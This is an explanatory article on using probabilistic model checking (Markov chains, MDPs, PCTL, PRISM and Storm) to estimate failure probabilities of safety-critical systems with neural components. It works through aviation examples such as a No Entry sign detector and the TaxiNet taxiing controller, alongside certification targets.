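# Estimating failure probabilities in safety-critical machine learning systems with probabilistic model checking

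## What probabilistic model checking computes

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that a system will behave in a specified way. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system, including the probabilities of possible events, and specifies the behaviour in a formal language. A program called a model checker then calculates the probability of that behaviour. In safety engineering, the behaviour is usually a failure, such as an airbag not opening in a crash. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys some 25 years of applications, including safety-critical ones in airbags, railway infrastructure, vehicle guidance and spacecraft.

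Many safety-critical systems now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data, such as a neural network that reads camera images or chooses actions. An engineer or regulator may want to know such a system's failure probability, which is the probability that a given bad event happens within a given time or number of steps, from a given starting point. The calculation is older than deep learning and works the same way with or without a neural network.

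### How it differs from testing and from ordinary model checking

Testing estimates a failure probability by sampling runs of the system and counting the failures. This works well when failures are common but badly when they are rare. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 runs on average, a team that carries out 100,000 independent runs still has a 37% chance of seeing none. Simulating a model is cheaper than testing the real system but has the same weakness. This is true even of statistical model checking, the most careful form of simulation, which attaches an error and a confidence level to the estimate.

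Ordinary model checking explores every state the model can reach and determines whether a failure is possible. Lecture slides from the developers of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, compare an ordinary requirement with a probabilistic one. The ordinary requirement, ¬EF fail, means that no path leads to a failure. The probabilistic requirement, P<0.1 [ F fail ], means that the probability of eventually failing is below 0.1. For a system with a noisy sensor, or a network that sometimes misreads an image, ordinary model checking nearly always finds that failure is possible, but it doesn't determine how likely failure is.

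Probabilistic model checking explores a model exhaustively, as ordinary model checking does, and also calculates the probabilities of events. Because it does not depend on observing failures in a sample, it can calculate the probability of an event too rare to appear in any affordable test campaign, though Kwiatkowska and colleagues caution that very low probabilities and large numbers of components can still make the analysis computationally demanding. Unlike a road test, which uses a real car on a real road, the calculation describes only the model. If the model omits icy roads, the computed probability does not account for failures on them.

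### States, transitions and policies

A state is a snapshot of all the model's variables, for example a vehicle's position, its speed and whether its backup sensor works. Time advances in steps. A Markov chain consists of a set of states, a starting state and, for every pair of states s and s′, a fixed probability P(s, s′) of moving from s to s′ in one step. The probabilities of moving out of a state or staying in it add up to 1. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state. If earlier events matter, the modeller can record them in the state, for example by making "two missed detections in a row" a state of its own. The probability of a particular run is the product of the probabilities of its transitions, so a run with transition probabilities of 1, 0.3 and 0.5 has probability 0.15.

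A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds choices. Each state has one or more actions, and each action a has its own probabilities P(s, a, s′) for the next state. The model assigns no probability to the choice of action. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, gives several reasons for leaving a choice open. The system may interact with an environment whose behaviour is unknown, have parts that run in parallel in no fixed order, or contain something too complex to model in detail. The choice can also be a real decision that a controller makes.

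A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The simplest policies depend only on the current state, while more general ones may use the whole history or choose at random. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, called the induced Markov chain. The mathematics is the same whether the policy is a handwritten rule, a neural network or an optimal policy found by the model checker.

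A policy that is good by one measure can be mediocre by another, and analyzing the induced chain can reveal this. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) demonstrate it on a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. Their model has about 22,500 states. They used the model checker Storm to find the policy with the highest probability of winning, which is 0.63. They then fixed that policy and used the induced chain to compute the probability that the players pick all the cherries in time. It was 0.77, whereas a policy chosen for the cherries would have reached 0.91. Similarly, a controller trained for speed or comfort has some failure probability, and there is no reason to expect it to be the lowest achievable.

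### Stating the failure in PCTL

The model checker needs the failure in a form it can process. The usual language is probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL. The modeller first attaches labels such as "failed" or "alarm" to states. Temporal operators then describe runs in terms of these labels. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, set out the core ones: X (in the next state), F (eventually), G (always) and U (until), with optional limits on the number of steps. An operator P around the description makes it a statement about probability. A typical failure query is

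P≤0.01 [ F≤100 failed ]

The requirement is that the probability of reaching a state labelled "failed" from the initial state within 100 steps is at most 0.01. For an MDP, it must hold under every possible policy.

The answer to such a query is yes or no. Often the probability is more useful, and the query P=? [ F≤100 failed ] returns it. On an MDP the probability depends on the policy, so the analyst asks for the largest or smallest value with Pmax=? or Pmin=?. The until operator U allows finer distinctions. For instance, P=? [ ¬alarm U failed ] is the probability that the system fails without first raising an alarm. Safety requirements rarely need queries much more complex than these.

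### The reachability equations

How does the program arrive at the number? Take a Markov chain, leave out the time limit for now, and write x(s) for the probability of ever reaching a failure from state s. If s is itself a failure state, x(s) = 1. If no sequence of transitions leads from s to a failure, x(s) = 0. For every other state,

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′), summed over all successors s′.

The last equation follows from considering the first step from s, which leads to exactly one successor and reaches s′ with probability P(s, s′). From s′, the probability of failing is x(s′) regardless of earlier states, because the next state depends only on the current one. The value x(s) is therefore the average of the successors' values, weighted by their transition probabilities. Each state whose value is still unknown has one such equation, so the problem becomes a system of linear equations.

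The averaging rule alone does not determine the value of a state that cannot reach failure. If a state "safe" leads only to itself, for example, the rule gives x(safe) = x(safe), which is true for any number. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) gives an example in which states that never reach the target leave the equations without a unique solution. A model checker therefore begins by searching the graph backwards from the failure states along every transition with nonzero probability, and it assigns 0 to any state the search does not reach. The remaining equations then have exactly one solution, a standard theorem that *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) restates. The search depends only on which probabilities are nonzero, so it answers the ordinary model-checking question of whether each state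 can lead to failure.

A time limit makes things easier. Let x_k(s) be the probability of reaching a failure from s within k steps. With no steps allowed, x_0 is 1 for failure states and 0 for all others. Each further step applies the averaging rule once:

x_{k+1}(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x_k(s′)

If failure states lead only to themselves, so that a failure still counts at later steps, the calculation for a limited number of steps is repeated multiplication of a vector by a matrix. The matrix P holds the transition probabilities, with one row for each present state and one column for each next state. The column vector x_k holds the values for a limit of k steps, and x_k = P^k · x_0. A limit of 100 steps takes 100 matrix-vector multiplications, with no equations to solve.

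### A worked example

Suppose a machine has to choose between two actions, A and B, at the start. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| From | To "degraded" | To "failed" | To "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, action A | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Start, action B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Degraded | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

"Failed" and "safe" are final: the machine stays there. So x(failed) = 1 and x(safe) = 0, and the equation for the degraded state gives

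x(degraded) = 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0 = 0.20.

Under action A, the failure probability from the start is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.020. Under action B, it is 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.97 × 0 = 0.014. Action B is safer, although only it can lead directly to failure.

The step-bounded calculation reaches the same figures by repeated multiplication.

| Steps allowed | From "degraded" | From start, action A | From start, action B |
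|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 2 or more | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.014 |

With a limit of one step, A looks perfectly safe and B does not, but with two steps A looks less safe than B. A failure query with too short a time limit can therefore favour the more dangerous design.

The ranking also depends on the figure of 0.20 for the degraded state. If that probability were d, the totals would be 0.10d for A and 0.01 + 0.02d for B, which are equal when d = 0.125. Below that value, A is safer. An analyst who estimated d from a handful of incidents could easily put it on the wrong side of 0.125, and exact arithmetic afterwards would not correct the error. Sampling would also make the actions hard to rank, because after a thousand simulated runs of each, the standard error of the difference between the two failure rates would be about 0.006, as large as the difference itself.

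### Minimum and maximum over policies

In an MDP the averaging rule has to deal with the choice of action. For the largest failure probability over all policies, each state takes the worst of its actions:

x(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′)

For the smallest probability, "min" replaces "max". These equations are no longer linear, but linear programming can still solve them, and so can policy iteration, which changes a policy until no change improves it further. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, most tools typically use value iteration because it scales better to large models. Value iteration starts with 1 for the failure states and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly applies the rule to all states. Each pass accounts for one more step into the future.

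In the example, the first pass sets the degraded state's value to 0.20. For the starting state, it gives a maximum of 0.010, from action B, and a minimum of 0, from action A. The second pass changes the maximum to 0.020, from A, and the minimum to 0.014, from B. The values do not change after that, because every run of this model ends within two steps.

When a model has loops, iteration may approach the exact probability without reaching it. Forejt and colleagues describe a system that attempts a task by a safe procedure, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise sends the system back to the start. If the system keeps trying, its probability of eventual success solves x = 0.3 + 0.7x, so it is exactly 1. Iteration gives 0.3 after one attempt, 0.51 after two and 0.657 after three, but never reaches 1. The program therefore has to stop at some point (Storm's default precision is one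 in a million), and some variants of the method guarantee how close the result is to the true value.

The meaning of the minimum and maximum depends on who makes the choice. If an environment that nobody controls makes it, the figure to report is the maximum, 0.020, because no behaviour of the environment can push the failure probability higher. If a controller still being designed makes it, the lowest failure probability its designers can achieve is 0.014, and the calculation also gives the choice that achieves it, which is B. If a trained network already makes the choice, the relevant figure is the failure probability of the chain it induces. For example, a network that picked A in 30% of starts and B in the rest would have a failure probability of 0.0158.

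To find the highest or lowest probability of ever reaching a failure, we need only consider policies that depend only on the current state and do not randomise, which keeps the search manageable. Under a time limit, the best or worst action can also depend on how many steps remain. In the example, the more dangerous action is B with one step left and A with two.

### Origins and present tools

Probabilistic model checking grew out of attempts to verify randomised programs in the 1980s. Some algorithms for computer networks make random choices to break ties, and their correctness was hard to prove by hand, especially when many processes run at once. Moshe Vardi presented the first method for concurrent probabilistic programs in 1985, according to *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013). It checked whether a property holds with probability 1, and the computation required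 grew doubly exponentially with the length of the property. Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis later reduced this to a single exponential. PCTL followed in the first half of the 1990s, for Markov chains and then for MDPs, partly to analyse the reliability and performance of computer networks. Researchers who applied probabilistic model checking to a fault-tolerant circuit design for nanotechnology also found a flaw in an earlier analysis of the design that had been done by hand.

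Work on PRISM began in Birmingham in 1998, and it was first released publicly in 2001. By 2024, it supported twelve types of model and had more than 400 case studies (PRISM, 2024). Storm is about a decade old. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes a modular program with exchangeable solvers that accepts PRISM's modelling language and others, including the fault trees familiar to reliability engineers. Both tools are open source and under active development. PRISM reached version 4.11 on 9 October 2026 (PRISM, 2026), and Storm reached version 1.14.0 in August (Storm, 2026). Storm 1.13.0, released in May, added step-bounded checking for models whose transition probabilities are known only as ranges (Storm, 2026). Such models matter a great deal when the probabilities come from data.

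Until recently, moving a finished model from one tool to another was awkward. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common binary file format that PRISM, Storm and the Modest Toolset now support. An analyst can now run the same model through two independently written programs and compare the answers, which is useful in safety work.

### The obstacle that a neural network presents

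Everything described so far assumes a table of transitions. The table can be very large. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that used models with more than 10^10 states. But a grey-scale camera image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has 256^10,000 possible values, or roughly 10^24,000. No program can list them all, let alone compute the output of a network with millions of parameters for each one.

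Besides size, the other difficulty is that some of the probabilities are unknown. A typical image classifier always produces the same output from the same pixels, so the randomness comes from which image the camera receives. When a pedestrian stands twenty metres ahead, the camera may receive any of an enormous number of images, depending on the light, the pedestrian's clothes and the dirt on the lens. Nobody has a formula for how probable each image is, so even unlimited computing power would not be enough to fill in the table. A network that chooses actions is easier to handle if the model has a modest number of states, because a program can evaluate the network in each of them. But real positions and speeds vary continuously, which makes the number of states infinite.

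Filling the gap with rough guesses is risky. In the board game, Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face of the die vary between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of fixing it at 1/6. The players' best achievable chance of winning then ranged from 0.43 with the least favorable die to 0.80 with the most favorable, and they observe that this mattered far more than how the players chose their fruit. A network's error rates play the same role in a safety model as the die's probabilities do in the game. The safety model has to represent the network and its camera with something small enough for a model checker, using probabilities from test data or from analysis of the network.

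## Defining the failure and the acceptable probability

A model checker computes the probability of whatever event the analyst labels as a failure, so the analyst has to choose that event, the starting conditions, the time horizon and the unit before building the model. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analysed a design for an aircraft warning system that illustrates these choices. A camera films the scene ahead of a taxiing aircraft, and a neural network looks for the No Entry signs that mark restricted parts of an airport. When the system confirms a sign, it alerts the crew.

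### From a hazard to a query

Several events in this design could count as the failure. The network may miss the sign in one image, the system may not alert the crew in time, or the aircraft may enter the restricted area. The last is the hazard itself, but it also depends on the pilot, who watches for signs and has the alert as a backup. A single missed image is easy to measure but matters little, because another image follows a fraction of a second later. Pai uses the missing alert, which is a failure of the whole warning system. Because the pilot remains the main protection, the safety assessment that Pai adopts classifies a missing alert as minor, with an acceptable probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. If the network alone were relied on to stop the aircraft, a missed sign would be far more serious and the acceptable probability far lower.

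The time horizon follows from the physics of stopping. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and about 20 more while braking. The system has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away, which leaves little more than a second. Pai's design decides on the basis of 12 images and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six, so seven misses make a failure. In a Markov chain whose states record how many images the system has processed and how many the network has missed, the requirement is

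P<0.0002 [ F≤12 seven_missed ]

The limit of 0.0002 comes from a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to combinations of causes. The earlier assessment allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs, and Pai halves this because a flight encounters two such signs on average.

The starting state also includes the assumptions that a sign is present, the camera works and nothing else in view looks like a sign. The query therefore doesn't cover false alerts, and Pai acknowledges that leaving them out makes the requirements too optimistic.

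When a system can start in many states, the reachability equations give a failure probability for each. The analyst can report the highest probability or an average weighted by how often each start occurs. Aviation targets are averages, which can hide a bad case. For example, if a tenth of landings are at night, a landing system that fails once in 10,000 night landings and never by day has an average failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per landing.

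### Why a network's error rate is not a failure rate

Suppose the network misses the sign in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses seven or more of 12 images, causing the system to fail, is about 0.00005, or one sign in 20,000. This is a quarter of the allowed probability. Pai finds that the system would just meet its target with a miss rate of 12.4%.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors in successive images are independent. Images taken within a second or so show the same sign in the same light, and a network that misses the sign in one image will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, the network misses a given sign in all 12 images or in none. The failure probability is then 10%, which is 2,000 times higher with the same error rate per image. Pai accepts that successive images are not independent and therefore uses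 the calculation only to set requirements. To verify that a real system meets them, engineers have to test it on realistic, correlated image sequences.

Some errors are harmless, such as missing a sign when the aircraft has already stopped. Others make further errors more likely. If a steering network misestimates a car's position and the car drifts, the camera then captures the road from an angle that may have been rare in the training data. A single error rate doesn't distinguish these cases, but a closed-loop model, which covers the whole cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, can because its states record how each error affects the system.

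The error rate also depends on the test set. According to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), using a measured failure rate as a proxy for the probability of failure on demand assumes that all inputs are equally likely, but the real mix of ordinary and critical situations is unknown. A network that misses 1% of signs by day and 20% at night misses about 2% on a test set in which 5% of the images were taken at night. At an airline that does half its taxiing at night, it would miss 10.5%.

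### Converting between steps, hours and demands

Model checkers often work in steps, while safety targets are usually per hour. A system that takes ten steps a second takes 36,000 in an hour. If each step independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the probability of at least one failure in the hour is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^36,000 ≈ 0.035, or about 3.5%.

To meet a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour at the same speed, the probability per step would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

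If the steps are not independent, the hourly failure probability can be much lower than 3.5%, because the failures cluster in fewer hours. It cannot exceed 36,000 × 10⁻⁶, or 3.6%, so assuming independence is close to the worst case when one bad step is enough for a failure. For the warning system, the same assumption is close to the best case, because a failure requires seven misses together and clustering makes that more likely.

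For systems that act only when an event triggers them, such as airbags, the natural measure is the probability of failure per demand. Multiplying it by the number of demands per hour gives an approximate hourly failure rate. If an airbag failed in one crash in 1,000 and a car crashed once in 100,000 hours of driving, the rate would be 10⁻⁸ per hour. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that, for questions about rates, analysts more often use a continuous-time Markov chain, in which random delays separate events, than a model with fixed time steps.

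### Targets in functional safety and aviation

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic systems that carry out safety functions. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. It gives one table of failure targets for functions that act on rare demands and another for those that act often or continuously.

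| Level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* explains that the hourly limits apply to the entire safety-related system. A network can therefore account for only part of the allowed failure rate, because the sensors, computer and brakes also fail sometimes. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe probabilistic model checking as a way to assess these levels. They cite an early airbag study in which analysts checked two contrasting designs against the relevant safety standards and identified the precise causes of the violations.

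*System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration, gives target failure probabilities for large civil aircraft in the United States. The targets depend on how severe the effects of a failure would be.

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most on the order of |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
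| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The figure of one in a billion comes from dividing a larger allowance among many failure conditions. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems accounted for roughly four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and the objective became less than one, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

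The FAA treats these values as guidelines and regards meeting them as some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence of compliance. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and designers have to assume that any single component can fail, regardless of its probability. Apart from narrow exceptions, a network whose error alone could destroy the aircraft would break this rule even if a model checker computed a failure probability of 10⁻¹².

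Aviation has also traditionally applied such numbers only to hardware. Pai explains that the guidelines for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and instead require more rigorous development where errors would have worse effects. A trained network does not fit this division well, because it is software, but engineers measure its quality by how often it is wrong.

### Current guidance on machine learning

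Where a safety assessment has to be quantitative, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, calls for performance metrics that give a conservative estimate of how likely each failure mode is. EASA's rulemaking on AI starts from this guidance, according to the terms of reference in its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. In one step of the guidance's suggested nine-step procedure, the applicant analyses how later processing, such as the warning system's six-of-12 rule, changes the network's failure probabilities. Probabilistic model checking could perform that calculation, but the procedure does not name it.

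EASA acknowledges in the same document that connecting probability in machine learning with safety analysis is difficult. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) attributes part of the difficulty to the two fields often defining the same key concepts differently. EASA also announced that it would initially accept only applications whose learned components do not need either of the two highest levels of development assurance, which aviation normally reserves for functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

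EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025 and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of its guidance that adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations with no human present. In an overview for a September conference of aviation directors, EASA (2026) ruled out lower safety expectations for AI, which suggests that the existing targets will carry over. The overview contains no numerical target for machine learning and does not mention probabilistic model checking.

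Developers therefore have objectives to meet but little official advice on how to meet them. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use for EASA's objectives. Outside aviation, *Characterisation of AI*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), lists two international documents from 2024: ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles and ISO/IEC 5469 on AI in functional safety generally.

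### How much testing the targets imply

If a system has failure probability p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, an engineer therefore needs about 3/p trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the engineer needs about 4.7/p trials in total.

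For a probability of one in ten thousand, the rule gives 30,000 trials. For one in a billion per hour, it gives three billion hours, equivalent to 1,000 aircraft flying continuously for more than 340 years. Even then, the result would apply only to the version and conditions tested.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, notes that operational testing alone cannot make a convincing case for such ultra-high reliability. The study uses conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with an assessor's prior beliefs and draws the most pessimistic conclusion those beliefs allow. This method can provide enough confidence when the target is less extreme. An extension of it also lets evidence about an old version of a system count towards a new one, provided that the assessor has grounds for relating the two failure rates.

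The usual reply is that nobody has to test for the rare event directly, because a model can combine evidence about the parts. The FAA notes that probability assessments for catastrophic outcomes normally involve combinations of failures. For example, a disaster might occur only if two separate channels fail in the same hour, each with probability 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If they fail independently, the joint probability is 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, just under one in a billion. Each channel then needs about 100,000 failure-free hours of testing, which is a lot but feasible.

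The weak point is the assumption that the two channels fail independently. If 1% of the first channel's failures have a cause that also disables the second, such as glare that blinds both cameras, the joint probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, or 300 times the target. Independent double failures account for nine-tenths of the target, so to meet it, fewer than about one in 300,000 of the first channel's failures could have a shared cause. Separate tests in which neither channel failed give no information about this fraction. EASA therefore advises applicants who duplicate a function to check that the errors are uncorrelated. Correlation is an obvious concern when two networks are trained on similar images.

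The reply also depends on the model including every important route to failure. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the analysts overlooked a failure mode with a probability of 10⁻⁴ per hour, this alone adds 10⁻⁷ per hour to the estimate, 100 times the target. The FAA generally doesn't consider a quantitative analysis enough on its own to show that a catastrophic failure is sufficiently improbable, and it asks applicants to justify their assumptions, data sources and techniques.

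These problems are much smaller for moderate targets. For the warning system's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the 3/p rule requires 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a missed alert, which a fleet of aircraft could supply. Testing the network separately might not take less data, since Pai's deliberately pessimistic formula requires about 26,400 independent images to measure the miss rate closely enough. At this level, a model is mainly useful for design, because an engineer can change the number of images or the confirmation rule and compute the new failure probability without repeating the flight tests.

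## Modelling a perception network from its test results

Pai's calculation needed only the network's miss rate, because the warning system only looks for signs. A network that steers an aircraft can make several kinds of mistake, and their effects depend on the aircraft's position and heading. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses such a network by replacing it and its camera with a small table of probabilities, calculated by counting the network's results on test images. For each true state of the aircraft, this table, called a perception abstraction, gives the probability of each estimate the network might produce.

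### The TaxiNet system

TaxiNet is the neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. It has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. From each image it estimates the cross-track error (cte), which is the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error (he), which is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's heading and the line. A controller steers according to these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another image. On the study's 11,108 test images, the network's average error was 1.185 metres in position and 7.86 degrees in heading.

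The industrial partner in the study defined two failures. The aircraft leaves the taxiway if it is more than 8 metres from the line, and it becomes hard to manoeuvre if it points more than 35 degrees away from it. The PCTL queries are

P=? [ F (|cte| > 8 m) ] and P=? [ F (|he| > 35°) ]

Position and heading vary continuously, so the researchers divided them into bins.

| Quantity | Far left | Left | Centre or straight | Right | Far right |
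|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position (metres) | −8 to −4.8 | −4.8 to −1.6 | −1.6 to 1.6 | 1.6 to 4.8 | 4.8 to 8 |
| Heading (degrees) | – | −35 to −11.67 | −11.67 to 11.66 | 11.66 to 35 | – |

They applied the same bins to the network's estimates, which turns a network that outputs numbers into a classifier and changes what counts as an error. When the aircraft is 1.5 metres right of the line, an estimate of 1.7 metres right falls in the wrong bin, but an estimate of 1.5 metres right counts as correct when the aircraft is actually 1.5 metres to the left.

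### From counted errors to a Markov chain

A confusion matrix counts how often the network gave each estimate for each true class. This is TaxiNet's matrix for heading, with each count followed in brackets by its fraction of the row total.

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 (0.957) | 91 (0.043) | 0 (0) | 2,101 |
| Straight | 2,139 (0.304) | 4,748 (0.675) | 148 (0.021) | 7,035 |
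| Right | 211 (0.107) | 744 (0.377) | 1,017 (0.516) | 1,972 |

The network puts 70% of the images in the correct heading bin. It often mistakes a straight heading for a left one but rarely for a right one.

Because each count is divided by its row total, the proportions of left, straight and right headings in the test set don't affect the probabilities. Doubling the number of straight images, with the same mix of conditions, would leave the middle row's probabilities unchanged. The mix of conditions within a row does matter, so a test set with too few night images is still a problem.

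The researchers built a five-by-five matrix for position in the same way. They treated errors in position and heading as independent, so the probability of a pair of estimates is the product of one entry from each matrix. They acknowledge that a joint matrix would be more precise, but it would have 225 entries instead of 34, with an average of only 49 test images per entry.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), the extended version of the study, gives the whole model in PRISM's language. At the start of each control step, the model draws the two estimates at random, using the probabilities for the aircraft's true state. The controller then picks a command from the estimates alone, by the rule below. "Left of centre" covers both bins on the left, and "right of centre" covers both on the right.

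| Estimated position | Estimated heading left | Estimated heading straight | Estimated heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of centre | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Centre | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right of centre | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

Finally, the command changes the true state. A turn shifts the heading by one bin, and an aircraft that ends the step pointing to one side also moves one position bin that way. If an aircraft pointing right turns right, its heading exceeds 35 degrees, which is a heading failure. The movement is deterministic, so every probability in the Markov chain comes from the network's errors.

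Neither query has a time limit. If the model ran forever, the aircraft would eventually fail in one way or the other with probability 1, because a failure can be reached from every state. The model therefore uses a constant, N, to end the run. Setting N to 3 allows two control steps.

### Two control steps by hand

Suppose the aircraft starts centred and straight. The right command is to go straight. The controller turns right instead if the network estimates a centred aircraft pointing left, or an aircraft left of centre that points left or straight. For a centred aircraft, the network's position estimate is "centre" with probability of about 0.84, left of centre with about 0.01 and right of centre with about 0.15. The probability of a wrong right turn is therefore roughly

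0.84 × 0.304 + 0.01 × (0.304 + 0.675) ≈ 0.27

and the probability of a wrong left turn is roughly

0.84 × 0.021 + 0.15 × (0.675 + 0.021) ≈ 0.12.

The printed probabilities, which have more decimal places, give 0.266 and 0.121, so the controller turns a perfectly placed aircraft off its line in 39% of first steps. Most of these turns do no lasting harm, because the next command usually corrects them.

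A heading failure within two steps requires a second turn in the same direction. After a right turn, the aircraft is right of centre and points right. The controller turns right again only if the network misclassifies both position and heading, placing the aircraft either left of centre and pointing left or straight, or in the centre and pointing left. The printed model gives this error a probability of 0.0368.

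After a left turn, the aircraft is left of centre and points left. A second left turn could follow if the network placed it in the centre and pointing right, but the network never mistook a left heading for a right one in the test images. The remaining possibility is that the network places the aircraft right of centre, with probability 0.001, and straight, with probability 0.043. The product is 0.000043. The total is

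0.266 × 0.0368 + 0.121 × 0.000043 ≈ 0.0098,

or about one run in 100. The probability of leaving the taxiway within two steps is zero, since the aircraft needs at least three steps to cross the bins between the centre and the edge.

Almost all of the 0.0098 comes from right turns. A second wrong turn is more than 800 times as likely to the right as to the left, because the network tends to place the heading too far to the left. An engineer could try to correct this bias, which the overall accuracy of 70% does not reveal.

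The model may be too optimistic. The figure of 0.000043 assumes that the two errors are independent. If one misleading feature, such as a tyre mark that resembles the centre line, caused both, the probability could be as high as 0.001. A count of zero in 2,101 images also doesn't make an error impossible. By the 3/p rule, it supports only the claim that the error occurs in fewer than about one image in 700. A point estimate of zero is therefore not conservative, although Păsăreanu and colleagues describe their abstraction that way. They also compute confidence intervals. For left turns, both corrections together would add at most about 0.0003 to the total. The independence assumption matters much more for right turns, because the figure of 0.0368 also depends on it.

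Each step moves the aircraft by whole bins, which are 3.2 metres wide in sideways position and about 23 degrees wide in heading. Converting the probability of 0.0098 into a rate per flight hour therefore requires a realistic estimate of how long such a movement takes.

### Adding a run-time guard

The researchers also added a run-time guard, a check that each image must pass before the controller uses the network's estimates. For this guard, they extracted logical rules that associate certain patterns of values inside the network with misbehaviour. They could not use standard checks, partly because TaxiNet outputs numbers instead of classes and partly because they had no access to its training data. Unlike the perception abstraction, which needs only the network's outputs, the guard also needs its internal values.

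Of the 11,108 test images, 9,125 (82.1%) pass the check. If an image fails, the system takes another. If ten in a row fail, it aborts, which could mean slowing down or alerting an operator. In the Markov chain, each image passes with probability 0.821 regardless of the aircraft's state, so the system needs an average of 1.22 images per step. The probability of an abort in any one step is 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million.

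The researchers recomputed the confusion matrices using only the images that passed. The table compares the estimates for an aircraft that points right, as well as the resulting failure probability.

| Probability | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Right heading estimated as right | 0.516 | 0.632 |
| Right heading estimated as straight | 0.377 | 0.320 |
| Right heading estimated as left | 0.107 | 0.048 |
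| Heading failure within two steps | 0.0098 | 0.0043 |

The last row repeats the two-step calculation with the guarded probabilities. Aborts are too rare in the model to change the result. The failure probability falls by 56%. The probability of mistaking a right heading for a left one, which is one of the errors that can cause a second wrong right turn, falls by a similar 55%.

The result of 0.0043 is slightly uncertain because the guarded position matrix contains inconsistent totals. The row for a centred aircraft has a printed total of 3,185, but its entries add up to 3,275. The printed row totals add up to 9,094, or 9,184 with that row corrected, and neither sum matches the 9,125 images that passed. The choice of total changes the probabilities in that row by about 3%, so the effect on the result is small.

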